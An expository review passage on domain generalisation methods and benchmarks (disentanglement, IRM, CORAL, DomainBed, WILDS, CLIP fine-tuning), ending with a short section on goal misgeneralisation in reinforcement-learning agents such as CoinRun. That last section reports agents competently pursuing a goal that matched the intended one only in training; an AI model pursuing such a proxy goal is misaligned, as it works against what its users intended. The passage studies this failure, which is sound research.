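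In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) separated failures of the extractor from failures of the predictor. They trained 1,080 variational autoencoders on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube, with seven partly correlated factors. Some models learned from single images and others from pairs of images that differed in one factor. Only the models trained on pairs became highly disentangled, and 29% of those scored above 99% on one common measure.

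In one test, the extractor learned from cubes of eight colours, but the predictor learned only from red cubes. The predictor then had to predict the other factors, such as position, for cubes of the remaining seven colours. More disentangled features correlated with lower errors, strongly for predictors built from decision trees and mildly for neural networks.

A small example shows why separating the factors helps. Suppose a model is trained to predict a cube's position p, and every cube in training is red. Let k be the cube's colour, with k = 0 for red. If the features are p + k and p − k, both equal p in training, so a predictor that uses only the first is perfect there but off by 1 when k = 1. If the features are p and k, k is always 0 in training. A decision tree can't split on a constant, so it uses only p and stays correct for every colour.

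This test resembles domain adaptation, since the extractor learned from unlabelled images of the new domain. The other tests were closer to domain generalisation. The relation between disentanglement and error was weaker with four cube colours that were also new to the extractor, and minor at best with 1,809 photographs of the real robot. Adding random noise to the training images helped much more than disentanglement in these tests. Models trained only on simulated images with added noise located the cube in the real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range along each axis.

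## Do the two families differ in kind?

Wang and colleagues give no explicit argument for their division, but their two objectives suggest one:

1. Predictors fail on new domains because they use information that varies from domain to domain.
2. A representation can either drop this information or store it apart from the rest.
3. A representation has no other way to deal with it.
4. Methods that change the representation therefore fall into two families.

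The argument also assumes that dropping the information and storing it apart are different things in practice.

### Does failure always come from information that varies?

A classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them does fail for this reason. But "varies" can mean either that a feature's distribution differs between domains or that its relation to the label does. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2021) defines domain-specific features by the difference in distribution. Age was domain-specific by this definition at the two hospitals in the earlier example, yet a model that used it worked at both. The first premise is plausible only for information whose relation to the label varies.

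Even then, some models fail because they ignore the domain, as the pneumonia predictor did during the outbreak. The share of patients with a cough had risen, and a classifier that also took this share as input could have inferred the higher prevalence and raised its predictions to match.

Wang and colleagues review a theory of this form by Gilles Blanchard and colleagues, in which the classifier h(P_X, x) depends on both the domain's input distribution P_X and the example x. This approach neither discards information about the domain nor gives it a separate part of each example's representation, so it is also a counterexample to the third premise.

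### When storing is a way of dropping

The disentanglement objective has a second extractor g_s for the domain-specific features and a reconstruction term. If we delete both, the penalty that keeps the two sets of features apart no longer applies, because only one set is left. This leaves the prediction loss on g_c(x) and any term that makes g_c(x) similar across domains. If there is such a term, the result is the domain-invariant objective.

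Domain Separation Networks show this directly. Without their reconstruction and difference losses, they become ordinary domain-adversarial training or MMD matching, depending on the similarity loss. Bousmalis and colleagues found that the additional parts also raised target accuracy in the MMD version, by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points on the same four transfers as before. But these parts are still meant to support invariance. Bousmalis and colleagues add the private encoders because they worry that a shared representation on its own can pick up noise that correlates with the shared features.

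The reduction works less neatly for other methods. Without its domain vector and decoder, DIVA still pulls the features of each class towards one prior shared across domains, which is a mild form of within-class matching. UndoBias without its offsets is an ordinary linear classifier trained on the pooled data.

All three methods nevertheless predict from the shared part alone. The finished model has the form f(g_c(x)), and one cannot tell from that form which family produced it. These methods store the domain-specific information during training to keep it out of the prediction.

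### Methods on the border

IRM is in the domain-invariant family, but Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as a way to "disentangle the observed pixels into latent variables" closer to the real causes. Their linear theorem shows what they mean. Suppose Z₁ is stable and Z₂ is not, and the observed inputs are Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁ − Z₂. Both inputs contain Z₂, so deleting one doesn't remove it. The representation has to average them to recover Z₁. IRM therefore has to separate Z₁ from Z₂ to discard Z₂, but it never has to represent Z₂ on its own.

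*Style Normalization and Restitution for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Jin, Lan and colleagues, 2021) proposes a module, SNR, that removes information and then restores some of it. SNR starts with instance normalisation. For each image and each channel (one feature measured at every position), it subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a channel has the values 2 and 4 at two positions, and a brighter version of the picture with more contrast gives 6 and 10, both pairs become −1 and 1. This removes the difference in style, along with any useful information in the brightness.

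SNR then computes the residual, which is the original value minus the normalised one. Here the residuals are 3 and 3 for the first picture and 7 and 9 for the second. A small network assigns each channel a weight *a* between 0 and 1, and the module multiplies the residual by *a* and adds the result back to the normalised features. Setting *a* to 1 restores the original values, and setting it to 0 leaves the style out. A further loss is lower when the restored part of the residual makes the class prediction more certain and the rejected part makes it less certain.

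Jin and colleagues describe SNR as disentanglement, but it separates task-relevant from task-irrelevant information rather than shared from domain-specific information. Wang and colleagues put SNR in the domain-invariant family, even though two of them, Cuiling Lan and Wenjun Zeng, co-wrote the SNR paper. *RobustSurg* (2025) applies the SNR module to surgical images and again describes the aim as disentanglement.

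Jindong Wang, the survey's first author, also co-wrote a paper on another hybrid, *Domain Generalization for Activity Recognition via Adaptive Feature Fusion* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The method recognises activities such as walking from wearable sensors, with groups of people as domains. Its network has a separate layer for each source domain. A domain classifier estimates how much a new example resembles each source, and the network averages the layers' outputs using those estimates as weights. The method also pushes the layers' features towards domain invariance, using an MMD penalty that pulls their distributions together. On three data sets, its average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 85.4%, 72.6% and 82.2%, compared with 82.9%, 70.5% and 78.4% for domain-adversarial training.

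### A feature that is reliable in two domains of three

These hybrids suggest that it is more useful to classify methods by whether the finished model can use domain-specific information than by whether they drop or store it. Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from fish, which are equally common, in photos, paintings and sketches. The outline indicates the right animal 80% of the time in every domain. The background, land or water, indicates the right animal 90% of the time in photos and paintings, but only half the time in sketches, where the artists choose backgrounds at random. Given the animal, the two cues are independent.

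| Rule | Photos | Paintings | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the outline | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the background | 90% | 90% | 50% | 76.7% |
| Follow the background in photos and paintings, the outline in sketches | 90% | 90% | 80% | 86.7% |

Matching within classes discards the background because the backgrounds of dogs are distributed differently in photos and sketches. IRM also discards it, because no single classifier that uses both outline and background is optimal in every domain. When the outline suggests a dog and the background a fish, the probability of a dog is 31% in photos and 80% in sketches. Both methods lose ten points of accuracy on photos and paintings by discarding the background.

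The result changes if the sketches have blank backgrounds. Blank backgrounds never occur in the other two domains, so a single classifier can use the background where there is one and the outline elsewhere. IRM's condition then allows the classifier to use the background, but distribution matching still penalises it. Bui and colleagues motivate their method with a similar example, also of dogs and fish in photos and sketches. Part of their case against invariance therefore applies to distribution matching but not to IRM.

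Now return to random backgrounds and add an unseen domain. Suppose its backgrounds behave as in photos with a probability of two-thirds and as in sketches otherwise. If a method identifies the right case with probability q, and follows the background or the outline accordingly, its expected accuracy is

(2/3)(0.8 + 0.1q) + (1/3)(0.5 + 0.3q) = 0.7 + 0.167q.

This exceeds the 80% from the outline alone only if q is above 0.6. The calculation also leaves out the worst case. If the new domain looks like photos but its backgrounds indicate the correct label only 10% of the time, a method that follows the background has an accuracy of 10%. Using domain-specific information helps only if the model can tell which source the new domain resembles, and if that information relates to the label in a similar way in both domains.

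### Domain-specific features as inputs

Bui and colleagues' method, mDSDI, gives the classifier both sets of features. It trains the invariant features adversarially, trains the domain-specific ones to predict the domain, and penalises the covariance between the two sets. To favour domain-specific features that transfer, it also sets aside one source domain at a time. It takes a trial training step on the other sources, then adjusts the domain-specific extractor and the classifier to reduce the error on the held-out domain. This step does not involve the invariant extractor.

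Bui and colleagues' theorem concerns the information that the features carry about the label. In a source domain, the best representation contains all the label information in the invariant features, plus an amount ε that exists only in that domain. If ε is positive, the invariant features alone contain less label information than the best representation. This is correct for the source domain, but the theorem doesn't cover unseen domains. In Colored MNIST, colour also adds label information in training, but a robust model must not use it. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem explaining when domain-specific features do harm in an unseen domain.

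They tested the idea on MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds. The digits were red, green or blue in the three source domains and orange in the target. Within each source domain, each class had its own background colour. In the target, each class had a background similar to its background in one of the source domains.

| Features and training | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invariant features only | 65.7% |
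| Domain-specific features only | 70.7% |
| Both, without the set-aside step | 80.4% |
| Both, without the covariance penalty | 81.4% |
| Full method | 89.7% |

Each component helped, but in this task the background is guaranteed to be useful in the target domain. On seven standard benchmarks without that guarantee, mDSDI averaged 67.9%, compared with 67.5% for CORAL, which only matches covariances.

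Chattopadhyay, Balaji and Hoffman (2020), in *Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance*, had already argued that adding source domains makes test data more likely to resemble at least one of them. Their method learns a mask for each domain that switches off some of the network's units, and penalises overlap between the masks. A unit can still be active for two domains out of three, like the background in the example. For a new image, the method averages the predictions under all the masks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried weighting the masks by the image's estimated similarity to each source, but this made no significant difference on unseen domains.

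### Domain information as a guide to the right classifier

A linear classifier can't exploit the background in the three-domain example even if it receives the domain as an input. It would need to weight the background more heavily than the outline in photos and less heavily in sketches, but the domain input only adds a constant to every score within a domain. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a general version of this for domains whose prediction rules differ. Its method, LADDER, therefore uses domain style only to choose among classifiers.

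1. Train one encoder for features that predict the label, with an adversarial penalty on domain information, and another for style features that predict the domain.
2. Freeze both encoders and fit a separate classifier for each source domain on the label features.
3. For a new domain, collect unlabelled examples and measure the distance d between the distribution of their style features and that of each source.
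4. Give each of the nearest sources a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ), where the number τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and average their classifiers' scores.

If two sources lie at distances 1 and 2 and τ = 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Steps 3 and 4 change no model parameters, but the method needs a batch of unlabelled target data, so it falls between domain generalisation and domain adaptation.

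The theory assumes that domains with similar styles have similar prediction rules. Two forests can look alike on camera and contain different animals, so this won't always hold. The experiments give a mixed picture of how much the style weights contribute:

| Method | Satellite images | Camera-trap images |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 46.7% | 34.6% |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7% | 44.4% |
| LADDER, nearest source only | 49.1% | 58.0% |
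| LADDER | 50.2% | 61.7% |

On the satellite images, where the task is to recognise land use and the source domains are years, equal weights do almost as well as style weights, so most of the gain over IRM there must come from other parts of the method, such as the separate classifiers. On the camera-trap images, with 64 source locations, the style weights add 17 points. But a competing method that also used unlabelled images from each location had a higher F1 score averaged equally across species, 14.7% against LADDER's 11.6%, so LADDER's advantage in accuracy doesn't extend evenly to rare species.

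### Invariance within subsets of domains

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal of invariance but no longer requires it across all the sources. It starts from an objective that rewards information about the label and subtracts a penalty for each pair of domains whose features differ within a class. Adding a domain adds pairs, and no penalty can be negative, so the best achievable value of the objective cannot rise. If the best representations satisfy the invariance exactly, all their penalties are zero, so the label information they carry cannot rise either.

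In the dog and fish example, a model trained on photos and paintings can keep the background, but adding sketches forces the model to discard it. Spurious features also count as label information, so whether discarding the background is harmful depends on the unseen domain, as with Bui and colleagues' theorem.

MESSI has six small networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to an image's features. Each expert aligns the features of a class mainly between the domains for which the router uses that expert. One expert could therefore align photos with paintings and keep the background, while another handles sketches. The router works from the image itself, so MESSI, unlike LADDER, needs no batch of target data.

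Nguyen and colleagues compared several versions with the same architecture on PACS:

| Alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| Across all domains | 87.1% |
| Across random subsets | 87.0% |
| Across subsets chosen by the router | 89.0% |
| The same, with losses for confident and balanced routing | 90.9% |

Aligning everything lowers the score by two points, which supports the objection to global invariance. Aligning within the chosen subsets avoids that drop, but it improves on no alignment only when the routing losses are added. The table doesn't include a version with the routing losses but without alignment, so it doesn't show how much alignment contributes to the final gain.

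Another test used rotated and coloured digits and increased the number of source domains while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. CORAL's accuracy fell by 2.6 points from its peak with a weak alignment penalty and by 7.9 points with one 500 times as strong. MESSI's fell by 1.9 points. The larger drop in accuracy under stronger alignment fits the theory better than the small difference between MESSI and weakly penalised CORAL does.

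### Keep the division or replace it?

The best reason to distinguish the two families is that disentangling methods keep a second set of features and can use it. DDG combines the variation features of one picture with the content of another, and LADDER uses style features to compare domains. Neither could work with an extractor that had removed everything domain-specific. The typical errors also differ. Matching tends to remove too much, as with age at the two hospitals, whereas a disentangling method can leave domain information in the shared features while appearing to have stored it in the second set.

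One argument for replacing the division is that it groups methods with conflicting assumptions and separates closely related ones. Matching feature distributions given the label and IRM both belong to the domain-invariant family, but in the example where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the first favours X₂ and the second selects X₁. Domain-adversarial training and Domain Separation Networks belong to different families, although one is a special case of the other. A more informative description would state what a method holds constant, across which domains, and what it does with the remaining information.

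| Method | What it tries to hold constant | Where | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Feature distribution | All sources | Discarded |
| IRM | Best classifier on the features | All sources | Discarded |
| SNR | Mean and variance of each channel | Every image | Partly restored |
| Domain Separation Networks | Distribution of shared features | Source and target | Stored, but unused in prediction |
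| mDSDI | Distribution of shared features | All sources | Input to the classifier |
| LADDER | Distribution of label features | All sources | Sets the weights of the source classifiers |
| MESSI | Feature distribution within each class | Subsets of sources | Other experts can use it |

The last column matters most for the dog and fish example, because it shows whether the model can use the background. A method's family doesn't determine this, since Domain Separation Networks and mDSDI both disentangle but only mDSDI uses the domain-specific part to predict. The two-way division reasonably describes how researchers build a training objective, but it is a poor guide to what a method assumes about the unseen domain.

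## Do these methods beat ordinary training on unseen domains?

Carefully tuned ordinary training (ERM) did about as well as any of the domain generalisation algorithms that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested under equal conditions. They built DomainBed, a common test for image classifiers, because earlier results were hard to compare. Papers usually reported gains over ERM, but they used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, and any of these differences could produce a gain.

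### DomainBed

The version of DomainBed presented at ICLR 2021 compares fourteen algorithms on seven datasets. Two are altered versions of MNIST, one with coloured digits and the other with rotated digits. The other five contain real pictures: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues. Each domain in a dataset serves in turn as the unseen one while the algorithm trains on the others.

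For the real pictures, every algorithm starts from the same ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photos, and uses the same random crops, flips and colour changes. Every algorithm, including ERM, gets 20 random settings of its hyperparameters, such as learning rate and penalty weight, for each unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times and trained 58,000 networks. The table gives average percentage accuracy over the seven datasets for three ways of choosing among the 20 settings.

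| Algorithm | Chosen on source data | Chosen by leaving out one source | Chosen on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

In the first column, CORAL leads ERM by 0.9 points, but no algorithm's advantage over ERM is statistically significant. The low averages of MMD and IRM come mostly from DomainNet, where they score 23.4% and 33.9% against 40.9% for ERM. Over the other six datasets, MMD averages 70.0%, IRM 70.6% and ERM 70.9%.

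The design of the test makes a near-tie more likely, because most of these algorithms turn into ERM when the penalty weight is close to zero. A search that finds no useful penalty can therefore still return a network about as good as ERM's. The result shows that tuning rarely found a penalty that helped, not that the penalties have no effect.

Some published gains disappeared in DomainBed's re-run. RSC, for example, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but reached 85.2% in the re-run, just below ERM's 85.5%. Network size mattered more than the algorithm. Moving ERM from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 66.6%, a gain about four times CORAL's lead over ERM.

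CORAL's lead over ERM does not always hold when the methods are rerun. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists older scores beside new runs. On PACS, CORAL beat ERM by 86.2% to 85.5% in the older scores but trailed by 82.9% to 84.1% in the new ones. On VLCS it stayed ahead. Chen and Seghouane's new runs on four datasets averaged 68.7% for ERM, 66.9% for CORAL and 68.9% for a domain-adversarial method that matches features within each class. The method that combines IRM with the information bottleneck averaged 64.8%, and the best of all the ResNet-50 methods averaged 69.5%. They used fixed optimisation settings, which is a harsher test for methods that depend on tuning.

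### Choosing a model without target data

An algorithm with 20 settings produces 20 networks, and someone has to pick one without knowing how it will do on the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a rule for this choice is incomplete. They tried three rules:

- **Source data.** Set aside a fifth of every source domain and pick the network with the highest accuracy there.
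- **Leaving out one source.** For each setting, train without one source domain, test on that domain, and repeat for every source. Then retrain on all the sources with the setting that did best on average.
- **Target data.** Pick the network with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the unseen domain. They call this an oracle and don't accept it as a valid benchmark.

In the two original training domains of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does. Choosing the network with the best validation accuracy on those domains therefore selects one that uses colour. Training on one domain and validating on the other has the same problem, because a network that learns colour in one still does well in the other. Detecting the mistake requires labels from the third domain, where the relationship between colour and label reverses.

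When models were selected using source data, IRM averaged 52.0% accuracy on Colored MNIST and ERM averaged 51.5%. When they were selected using target data, IRM reached 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. IRM's lead of about ten points, on a task built to demonstrate it, therefore depended on target data, which is not available in domain generalisation.

The averages near 52% also combine very uneven results. DomainBed holds out each of the three colour domains in turn. If the reversed domain is among the sources, colour predicts the label only about 45% of the time in the pooled data, so even ERM has to rely on shape and can reach about 75%. If the reversed domain is held out, a model that relies on colour gets 10%, which brings the average over the three domains to about 53%.

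Another drawback of leaving out a source is that the settings that work best with fewer domains may not be the best for the full set. ERM's overall average fell by 3.4 points under this rule, about two of them because of Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any of the rules, but in their own table CORAL is 1.8 points ahead under this one. Choosing on target data instead raised ERM by 2.1 points, more than twice CORAL's lead in the first column. For anyone using these methods, a better way of choosing the network could help more than a better penalty.

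### How disentangling methods score

None of the fourteen algorithms has all the parts of the disentanglement objective. SagNet comes closest. It alters the style of the features during training so that the classifier relies on style less, and it averaged 67.2%, second only to CORAL. DIVA appears only through a published score on rotated digits, where it reached 97.2% and DomainBed's ERM reached 98.0%. Bui and colleagues reported 67.9% for mDSDI, 1.3 points above DomainBed's ERM.

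Chen and Seghouane's comparison includes one disentangling method, ADRMX, which splits features into a domain-specific part and a remainder. It scored 68.5%, compared with 68.7% for ERM, and needed twice as much memory and almost 50% more time. On this limited evidence, disentangling methods score no further from ERM than invariance methods do.

Few disentangling methods have gone through the same test, probably in part because it takes a lot of computation and their objectives are hard to tune. These objectives often have three or more penalty weights. If each weight works in only a third of its range, 20 random settings will almost certainly include a good one when there is a single weight to tune. With three weights, only one setting in 27 is good, so there is a 47% chance that none of the 20 will work.

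Many published scores also relied on data from the target domain, so they can't simply be added to DomainBed's table. DDG used this data to choose the model, Domain Separation Networks used it for training, and LADDER, by Jiang and colleagues, used it for prediction.

### Natural shifts

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that a cartoon classifier trained without cartoons has little practical use, since collecting a few labelled cartoons is easier. They suggest hospitals and cities as more realistic domains. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets of that kind, assembled with the help of experts in each application. It includes only shifts that clearly lowered performance, so it can't be used to estimate how often a change of domain does harm.

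The table compares ERM, CORAL and IRM on six of the datasets. The second column gives ERM's score without the shift. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for the camera traps, where they are F1 scores averaged over species. For satellite images and online comments, the last three columns give the accuracy on the worst region or group.

| Task, with its domains | ERM, no shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
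|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images (hospitals) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Animals (camera traps) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 |
| Genetic changes in cells (laboratory batches) | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 |
| Land use in satellite images (years and regions) | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| Code completion (software repositories) | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 |
| Toxic online comments (demographic groups) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

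Koh and colleagues ran CORAL and IRM on nine of the ten datasets. Leaving out the comments dataset, CORAL beat ERM on one of the remaining eight, and IRM on none. The comments dataset poses a different problem, because every group in the test also appears in training, but some groups are rare. Both methods beat ERM there, but Koh and colleagues attribute the gains to the code for CORAL and IRM, which sampled the rare groups more often, and not to the penalties. A method that directly minimises the error on the worst group did better than both, with 70.0% accuracy on that group.

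Koh and colleagues chose settings using a third set of domains, such as cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. This worked at least as well as choosing on familiar domains, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got worse results when they held out a source domain to choose settings. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. The animal dataset has 323 cameras, so a held-out group of cameras resembles the rest, whereas a network's performance on cartoons is a poor guide to its performance on photos.

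The tumour results call for some caution. Scores varied by six to eight points between repeated runs, and ERM can score much higher than it did in WILDS. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports 94.7% for plain ERM on the same dataset, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 73.3% for ERM and 94.8% for MBDG, a method that first learns how images change from one training hospital to another and then penalises predictions that such a change would alter. Given the higher ERM score in *OoD-Bench*, MBDG's lead is not clear evidence that invariance beats ordinary training. The set-ups differ in several ways, so pretraining may not be the whole reason ERM scored higher there. On satellite images, MBDG was only one point ahead of ERM.

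### New appearances and unreliable cues

Ye and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks mix two problems that call for different methods. Let z stand for features that do not determine the label, such as colour or background, with density p in the training data and q in the test data. **Diversity shift** measures how much of the data has values of z that occur on one side only:

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two.

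**Correlation shift** measures how much the relation between z and the label changes where both sides overlap:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values of z that occur in both.

Suppose half the digits are red and half green in both the training and test sets, and that colour indicates the right label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. For each colour, the probabilities of the two labels each change by 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Multiplying this by the weight √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 gives 0.8 per colour, so the correlation shift is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. The diversity shift is 0. If all the test digits were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0.

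For real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to distinguish training from test examples, then use its features to estimate diversity shift and correlation shift. PACS, Office-Home, and the camera-trap and tumour images show mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, a modified version of the CelebA celebrity faces, and NICO, which contains photos of animals and vehicles, show mainly correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still recommends using the distinction to sort benchmarks. However, the estimate requires labelled test data, so it can't be used to choose a method for a truly unseen domain.

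The algorithms again had 20 settings each. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Algorithm | Diversity shift, average of four datasets | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| V-REx | 70.0 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| MMD | 69.7 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 69.6 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 |
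| CORAL | 69.5 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 |

None of the sixteen algorithms in the study consistently beat ERM on both kinds of shift. The rankings differ because the source domains show one shift but not the other. In Colored MNIST, colour is more reliable in one source than in the other, so IRM and V-REx can penalise that difference. In PACS, the sketches lack cues that every source has, so comparing photos with cartoons doesn't show how a network will respond without them. Penalising the differences between sources may also remove useful features. A network that has learned a wider range of features is more likely to classify the sketches correctly.

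### Are these the wrong tests?

Defenders of invariance can fairly reply that most benchmarks lack the shift their methods were designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that in DomainBed, only Colored MNIST changes the relation between picture and label. A method can't gain from removing an unreliable cue if every cue stays reliable. They also concede that a negative result holds only for the setting tested. When experimenters reverse a cue, IRM can beat ERM by a wide margin, as in the test with biographies and gender. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) likewise notes that most of the methods beat ERM on toy problems such as Colored MNIST.

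But CelebA and NICO are real photographs with the kind of shift IRM is designed for, and IRM averages 79.4% on them against 79.7% for ERM. Ye and colleagues also chose the models for Colored MNIST and CelebA using test data, which should have favoured methods with a penalty to tune, such as IRM. So although the type of shift explains why IRM doesn't beat ERM on PACS, it doesn't explain the results on CelebA and NICO.

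Choosing IRM over ERM also requires someone to expect a cue to reverse, because the network that uses the cue will have higher accuracy on the sources. Anyone who knows which cue will reverse can often remove it directly, and on Colored MNIST, removing the colour worked better than IRMv1. The case for IRM is strongest when nobody has identified the cue and its reliability already varies between the sources. IRM's defenders need evidence from natural datasets of that kind, which CelebA and NICO haven't provided.

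### Large pretrained models

Most of these comparisons began with networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Newer work often starts from CLIP, a model trained to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Because it already has useful features, fine-tuning it on a few thousand photos and cartoons from the source domains risks damaging them.

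Two kinds of method try to prevent this. The first is weight averaging, used in SWAD and MPA, which takes the mean of the network's weights over many training steps. This tends to give a solution where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. The second kind keeps the fine-tuned network close to the original. MIRO does this for the network's internal features, and CLIPood does it for the weights and outputs. Nguyen and colleagues also list methods that train only prompts, small added modules or low-rank changes to the weights.

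In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared such methods with ERM and CORAL. All of them started from an open version of CLIP and were trained on DomainBed's five real-image datasets, with the settings each method's authors recommend. They also split the test images by how well the original model had learned them, using an alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between the model's representations of an image and its correct label before fine-tuning. They counted images that scored at least 0.21 as well aligned. They discarded those below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text.

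| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MPA | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO and MPA together | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| ERM with target data included | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

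The model scored six points lower after ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) than without it. Weight averaging prevented this drop, but CORAL did not. Several methods, none of which works by matching the source domains, beat ERM by more than six points here, and CLIPood beat it by almost thirteen. In the first DomainBed results, ERM had been hard to beat.

Fine-tuning itself must cause most of the loss under CORAL, since ERM lost nearly as much. The comparison doesn't include CORAL combined with weight averaging, so a matching penalty might still improve a better fine-tuning method. It also includes no disentangling method. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) applies that approach to CLIP by disentangling classification from domain-aware representations. It avoids simply removing domain information on the grounds that forcing a pretrained model to be fully invariant could make it forget useful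 features.

Pretraining has not solved the problem either. CLIPood is about six points behind the model that also trained on target data on well-aligned images and almost 19 points behind on poorly aligned ones, so its accuracy falls more when alignment is poor. On the camera-trap images as a whole, CLIPood reached 58.5% and the model with target data 92.4%.

### Were the "unseen" domains in the pretraining data?

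A sketch may be new to a network trained only on ImageNet photos, but the web contains many sketches. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, ambiguous or "renditions", meaning sketches, paintings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. They then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to sort 200 million web images. At strict thresholds, at least 7.9% of the images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.

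Earlier work had removed near-copies of test images from such a collection and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the earlier work had removed particular pictures but left others in the same style. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images that the classifier had marked as natural. The table gives percentage accuracies on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong style.

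| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images did not fall. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more natural images doesn't seem to close the gap. It does help somewhat, since a model trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

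Teterwak and colleagues found that the alignment score predicted accuracy much better than an image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data, which was only a weak predictor. These findings are compatible because a model may not learn much from one close neighbour but can learn how a style depicts a dog from millions of pictures in that style.

Contamination probably doesn't inflate all scores equally. A method that stays close to the original model also keeps what that model learned from web sketches, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite it. Part of CLIPood's lead on PACS or DomainNet may therefore come from retained knowledge of the target style rather than generalisation to a new one. Retained knowledge can't easily explain the whole lead, because CLIPood is also ten points ahead of ERM on poorly aligned images. The distinction hardly matters for classifying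 sketches, but it does matter for images from a new hospital scanner or a camera in an unfamiliar forest, which may have no counterpart on the web.

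## Can they keep an AI system from pursuing the wrong goal outside its training data?

A classifier that fails in a new domain gives wrong labels, but a system that takes actions can also keep its skills and use them for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study this failure in agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when such an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They think this may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can bring about very bad outcomes.

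### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably accidental.

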